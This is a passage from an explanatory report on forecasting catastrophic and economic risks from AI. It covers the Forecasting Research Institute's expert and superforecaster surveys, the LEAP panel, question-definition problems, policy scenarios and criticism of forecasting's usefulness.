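(These are medians, so the rows don't add up to the totals.)

Karger concludes that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about the timing. Their answers about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future support this conclusion. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three of the 11 sceptics said never. Sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before businesses and governments adopted what laboratories had built. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

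But timing can't be the whole explanation. The sceptics gave a 7.6% chance to one of the bad outcomes before 2100 but only about 0.1% to an existential catastrophe, so nearly all of the harm they feared this century fell short of one. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, while the sceptics put it at 1%. The groups may therefore disagree about how bad the outcome would be, despite their similar totals over 1,000 years. Those totals also depend on forecasts ten centuries ahead, and nobody has shown that people can forecast that far.

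### Different starting assumptions

Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that people are hard to wipe out, so a claim of extinction within decades needed a very strong argument. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals extinct, and thought it would be surprising if humanity survived alongside something much more intelligent than itself.

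One concerned participant noticed that the two groups also broke the problem up differently. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed what would have to go right for it to survive. In an invented example, five steps towards extinction with a 40% chance each give an extinction risk of about 1%, while five steps towards survival with an 80% chance each give a risk of about 67%. The choice of list accounts for much of the difference, even though none of the individual chances looks extreme.

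The evidence for a deeper difference in worldview comes mostly from what participants wrote, and Karger admits that such a difference is harder to test with data. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the institute's summary objected that this shows a difference in worldview only if the same people trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they like. Another reader thought the pattern might come from the debate itself, because anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while the other side can point to the past.

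Questions about topics other than AI could help separate these possibilities. Karger would like to know whether people who fear AI also think the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If they do, their view of AI may partly reflect a general belief that the world is fragile.

### Looking for better questions

Perhaps the 2023 participants missed the best cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and Karger conducted three of the interviews. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named a plausible event, often by 2030, that would change their estimate, and gave the new figure. Next they supposed this event had happened and looked for a later one, which produced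 a branching path of warning signs. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters, all from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each. The team used these quick forecasts and other judgements to choose a smaller set for closer study. It then compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average.

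The best of these 2030 questions was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from doing things such as voting, travelling or using their money. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, while the best popular question scored 0.28%. But much of the 3.55% came from one superforecaster, whose answers show that an unlikely event can be a good crux if it accounts for enough of the risk. This person thought the event only 0.5% likely but said it would raise their estimated risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's total risk depended on that scenario. For the imaginary sceptic, only a tenth of the risk depended on the evaluators' finding.

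The ninefold advantage probably overstates what the interviews achieved. The researchers picked many of the interview questions for their high scores in the first round, partly with the same eight superforecasters, but picked the comparison questions for their popularity. People on forecasting sites also weren't trying to write questions about extinction. The study shows that popularity is a poor guide to what would change these forecasters' minds, but even the best questions scored only a few per cent of the maximum, so it doesn't show that better questions would resolve the disagreement.

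### Could people move more than they expect?

The finding that early evidence would change little comes from judging each crux separately. Karger points out that several could resolve by 2030 and together have a much larger effect. Asking about every combination of 30 questions would be impossible, but McCaslin and colleagues used four questions and had seven superforecasters judge all 16 possible outcomes. If all four warning signs appeared, their average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. Several warning signs together could therefore greatly raise sceptics' estimates of the risk. However, two of the four questions extend to 2050, so the full answer won't be known by 2030.

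People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Karger says he hasn't seen good data on this, and the evidence from these projects isn't reassuring. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention. When the concerned group estimated the risk if AI had killed people in two separate and increasingly deadly events, their median was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Two superforecasters in the conditional trees study roughly quadrupled their estimates between July 2023 and early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been responding to events in between, or they may have reconsidered while working through the scenarios.

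The sample also limits the result. With only 22participants, the ranking of many cruxes could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and people with less extreme views might learn more from the same events. Participants on the same side often disagreed about what a crux would mean. Some concerned participants would find it reassuring if evaluators discovered dangerous abilities, since it would show that the tests worked.

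At least one of the events has essentially happened already. The 2023 list included a question about AI solving novel mathematical problems, which the median sceptic thought 20% likely and the median concerned participant 10%. By October 2026, according to Todd's review, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Neither group had expected this to change their risk estimates much. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't. Researchers could now ask the participants whether their estimates moved as little as they predicted. The evaluator question will take longer to test, because most of the agreement it could produce depends on the answer being "no", which nobody can confirm until the end of 2030.

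## How can forecasts be made useful for decisions on AI?

An official may be unable to use even an accurate forecast if it comes without reasons. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says it is very hard for a policymaker to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can name the mechanisms behind their view. An official who has to defend a decision can repeat an analyst's argument, but can't do much with a crowd's forecast of 12%.

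Karger's main example is the US intelligence agencies, as described in a paper by Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz. Research had shown that crowd forecasts were accurate, and people inside the agencies tried to introduce them, but the agencies never made them part of their internal reporting. Karger attributes this partly to bureaucracy and partly to incentives, since a bad forecast might make the person who gave it look bad and a good one might be forgotten. Decision-makers also wanted to dig into the reasoning and weren't ready to "just take a number and run", which Karger says might be a good thing.

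He contrasts this with the retail sales index he helps produce, which his colleagues at the Chicago Fed do use when they discuss the economy. They can see which data went into it and how the model works. A forecast based on judgement has no such model, so the forecaster's written reasons have to show how it was reached. The tournaments that made Tetlock well known measured accuracy, with little attention to the quality of explanations.

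On a Harvard Kennedy School panel in June 2026, Karger also advised researchers to start with questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasting can help answer them. He said researchers often start with the literature instead, which may be a poor way to produce anything relevant to policy (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the same panel, said that success in disaster management means that 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. An official who thinks this way wants to know how much harm an action would prevent, but the 2022 tournament's headline figures give only the size of the danger.

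### Asking the same people again

Karger wants a running record of AI forecasts, modeled on economists' inflation surveys. The closest so far is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. It has more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer new questions roughly every month and explain their answers. The first three rounds produced 1.7 million words of explanation.

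Karger and colleagues found that about half of the variation in those early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Even an official who knew which expert to trust would therefore still get a wide range of possible outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first repeated a question in spring 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Panellists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so the increases reflect changed opinions rather than a change in who took part. The averages moved little, but 15% of participants raised their rating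 by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

Even a monthly survey can go out of date quickly. In the same round, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched a dashboard that asks four leading AI models for their forecasts and can update them much more often. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' median chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% among LEAP's experts. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One AI model had matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting test in July, but that is weak evidence of how well it forecasts rare catastrophes,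 as are superforecasters' own records.

### What exactly did the question ask?

In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Anyone who remembered the forecast as "a 50% chance that a government restricts an AI model" would have thought the event had just happened.

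The distinction matters to a company that needs to know whether a government might block its planned launch. An official who wants to know whether governments will act against dangerous models at all would count the June order. For that official, the 50% was too low from the start because it covered only one way a government can intervene.

In a later, closer case, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This did concern an initial release, but a request the company agreed to may not count as a government restriction. FRI had said it would watch GPT-5.6, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have announced a ruling.

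The panellists' reasons are more useful here than the 50% figure. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to new EU powers that would take effect in August 2026 and to Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back a Mythos model. Those who expected a later one thought companies' voluntary restraint would replace government orders. The GPT-5.6 episode fits the second argument fairly well, and an official could see that without waiting for a ruling.

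FRI has misreported one of its own questions. Its first LEAP report stated that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal, following up a point by another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, showed that FRI had asked participants to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened.

The two answers can differ a lot. Imagine a forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. Her best guess for the panel is:

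(20% × 90%) + (80% × 10%) = 26%

So she would answer 26% while believing 20%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question as asking for a probability, so the published figure probably mixes two kinds of answer.

FRI corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. Karger defended the question because a panel vote lets researchers score forecasts on questions that would otherwise have no agreed answer. He called the point useful but said it had no large effect on the report's main results, which seems right for a survey with 18 questions. But people outside the field were more likely to repeat this figure than any other, and the mistake was the kind Karger warns about when he argues for careful definitions.

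Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, made a related complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It said FRI's summary of a later LEAP round left out nuance in the full report about when superforecasters expected AI to beat FRI's test. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint matters because most officials will only read the summary.

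### From scenarios to policies

Many LEAP questions ask for a forecast assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at most mental and physical work. The table gives the median expert's answers. The health figures come from a later round, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

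| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

(Catastrophe again means the death of over 10% of humanity within five years.)

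The table compares two kinds of future. It doesn't estimate what any policy would do, so it can't be read as a list of the harms and benefits of slowing AI down. With 8 billion people alive, an extra eight percentage points of catastrophe risk means at least 64 million expected deaths. Saving 1.1 million people a year from three diseases would take almost 60 years to make up for that, although longer lives for everyone else could outweigh those deaths.

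An invented example shows why. Suppose half of all possible futures contain an arms race between countries over AI. The risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without one, however fast AI improves. Progress is rapid in 90% of the futures with a race and in 10% of those without. The forecasts would then be:

Risk if progress is rapid = (90% × 11%) + (10% × 1%) = 10%

Risk if progress is slow = (10% × 11%) + (90% × 1%) = 2%

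These are the same figures the experts gave for 2100, but in this example slowing AI down would save nobody, and only preventing the race would help. LEAP's participants seem to think that speed itself is dangerous, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But nobody knows how much of the eight-point gap they would attribute to speed. Even if speed accounted for all of it, a law that made rapid progress 10 percentage points less likely and slow progress 10 points more likely would cut the risk by only 0.8 points.

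One way around the problem is to ask about more conditions. In the invented example, someone who asked separately about futures with and without an arms race would find that speed made no difference. Alexander, who discussed this with FRI staff, notes that ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but feasible with AI. But about a year earlier, FRI had found that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens as a result.

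Karger has also set out to ask about policies directly. In 2024 he told Rodriguez and Harris about a project on nuclear risk with the Open Nuclear Network, a think tank. Nuclear specialists would first suggest questions whose answers might change their minds. A panel of about 100 experts, joined by some superforecasters, would then forecast the answers. Finally, the specialists would list possible policies, and both groups would forecast what would happen if governments did or didn't adopt each one. This was still a plan when Karger described it, but it is close to what Kayyem wants, because the difference between the two forecasts is the harm a policy would avoid. However, only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked, since a government either adopts a policy or doesn't.

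### What economists expect, and what they would do about it

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. (The Chicago Fed published it as a working paper, with the usual notice that the views are not the bank's.) They surveyed economists, employees of leading AI companies, AI policy researchers at US think tanks, superforecasters and the general public. The economists came from top-100 departments, major conferences on AI and the economy, and among those who publish on the subject.

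Arguments about AI and jobs often mix three questions: how capable AI will become, how capable AI would affect the economy, and what governments should do about it. The researchers asked about each separately. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic outcomes both overall and under each scenario. They also estimated how six policies would affect growth and employment, and said whether they supported them.

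On average, the economists put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%. Even so, the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, a little above the 2% or less in most official and private forecasts. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, with the richest tenth of households holding 80% of wealth. They expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. Experts attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

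Economists' long-run forecasts varied mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If a government tracked only AI's test scores, its economic advisers might therefore still disagree about the effects even after the rapid scenario came true. The government would learn more from tracking how businesses adopt AI and what happens to the affected workers.

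Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three. The two groups had given the same median forecast for growth, but that agreement didn't lead them to the same policies.

### Would people who disagree about the risk back the same measures?

Karger has wondered whether people who disagree widely about AI risk would still back the same law, but he has not shown that they would. Rodriguez made this point more confidently about the 2023 debate, in which the two sides gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over 1,000 years. She thought this pointed to "lots of the same precautions", even if one side felt less urgency.

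But the difference in urgency could matter a great deal, because someone who expects the danger centuries from now can support research on AI safety and still oppose any law that slows companies down today. The 1,000-year figures therefore suggest agreement more on inexpensive, long-term measures than on expensive ones.

Experts and superforecasters may find it easier to agree about disasters smaller than extinction. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who in 2022 were much less worried than experts about extinction, gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of one by then. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks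 or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, has said that superforecasters and specialists have so far agreed fairly closely on how AI affects biological and cyber risks, and on which safeguards would work.

An official could reasonably take this as a sign that both groups would support protecting power grids and hospitals from AI failures. But people can expect an accident without supporting a particular law to prevent it. To test Karger's idea, researchers would have to ask both groups which measures they would accept and at what cost, as the economics survey did for its six policies.

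### The case that forecasting is overrated

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues that the field has already had its chance to prove useful. Funders in the effective altruism movement have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, including tens of millions for FRI. The same movement can cite hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. The essay's author sees no comparable case where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision, and thinks people keep funding forecasting because they enjoy it. He compares its supporters to cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who start with a tool and then look for a problem. Karger concedes part of this criticism in his brief advice at Harvard on where researchers should start.

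Rosenberg replied that FRI's research has informed AI companies' safety policies and that FRI has advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. FRI shares those details with its funders and lets them judge. He thinks FRI should be compared with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure. He accepted some of the criticism, conceding that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. He would like to be able to tell officials which experts to trust. He thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, ideally by people who disagree, but says such reports often don't exist.

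The best example Karger could discuss in public is the decision by Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, to offer grants for better AI benchmarks. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament helped persuade the funder. Participants predicted that AI would soon max out most existing benchmarks, and their answers showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle the dispute over risk. The forecasts did affect a decision, but it was a decision to fund more research, and the funder already took forecasting seriously. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a practitioner complains that even organisations in the effective altruism movement seldom use forecasts for their own decisions.

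One reader of Rosenberg's reply raised the more basic objection that influencing a decision isn't the same as improving it. Another thought the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made companies' safety policies worse. Confidential case studies can't answer either objection publicly, but researchers could do so with a randomised trial that gives forecasts to only some decision-makers and compares their choices with those of the rest. A researcher with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, wrote in the same discussion that she knew of no such trials but was working on one.
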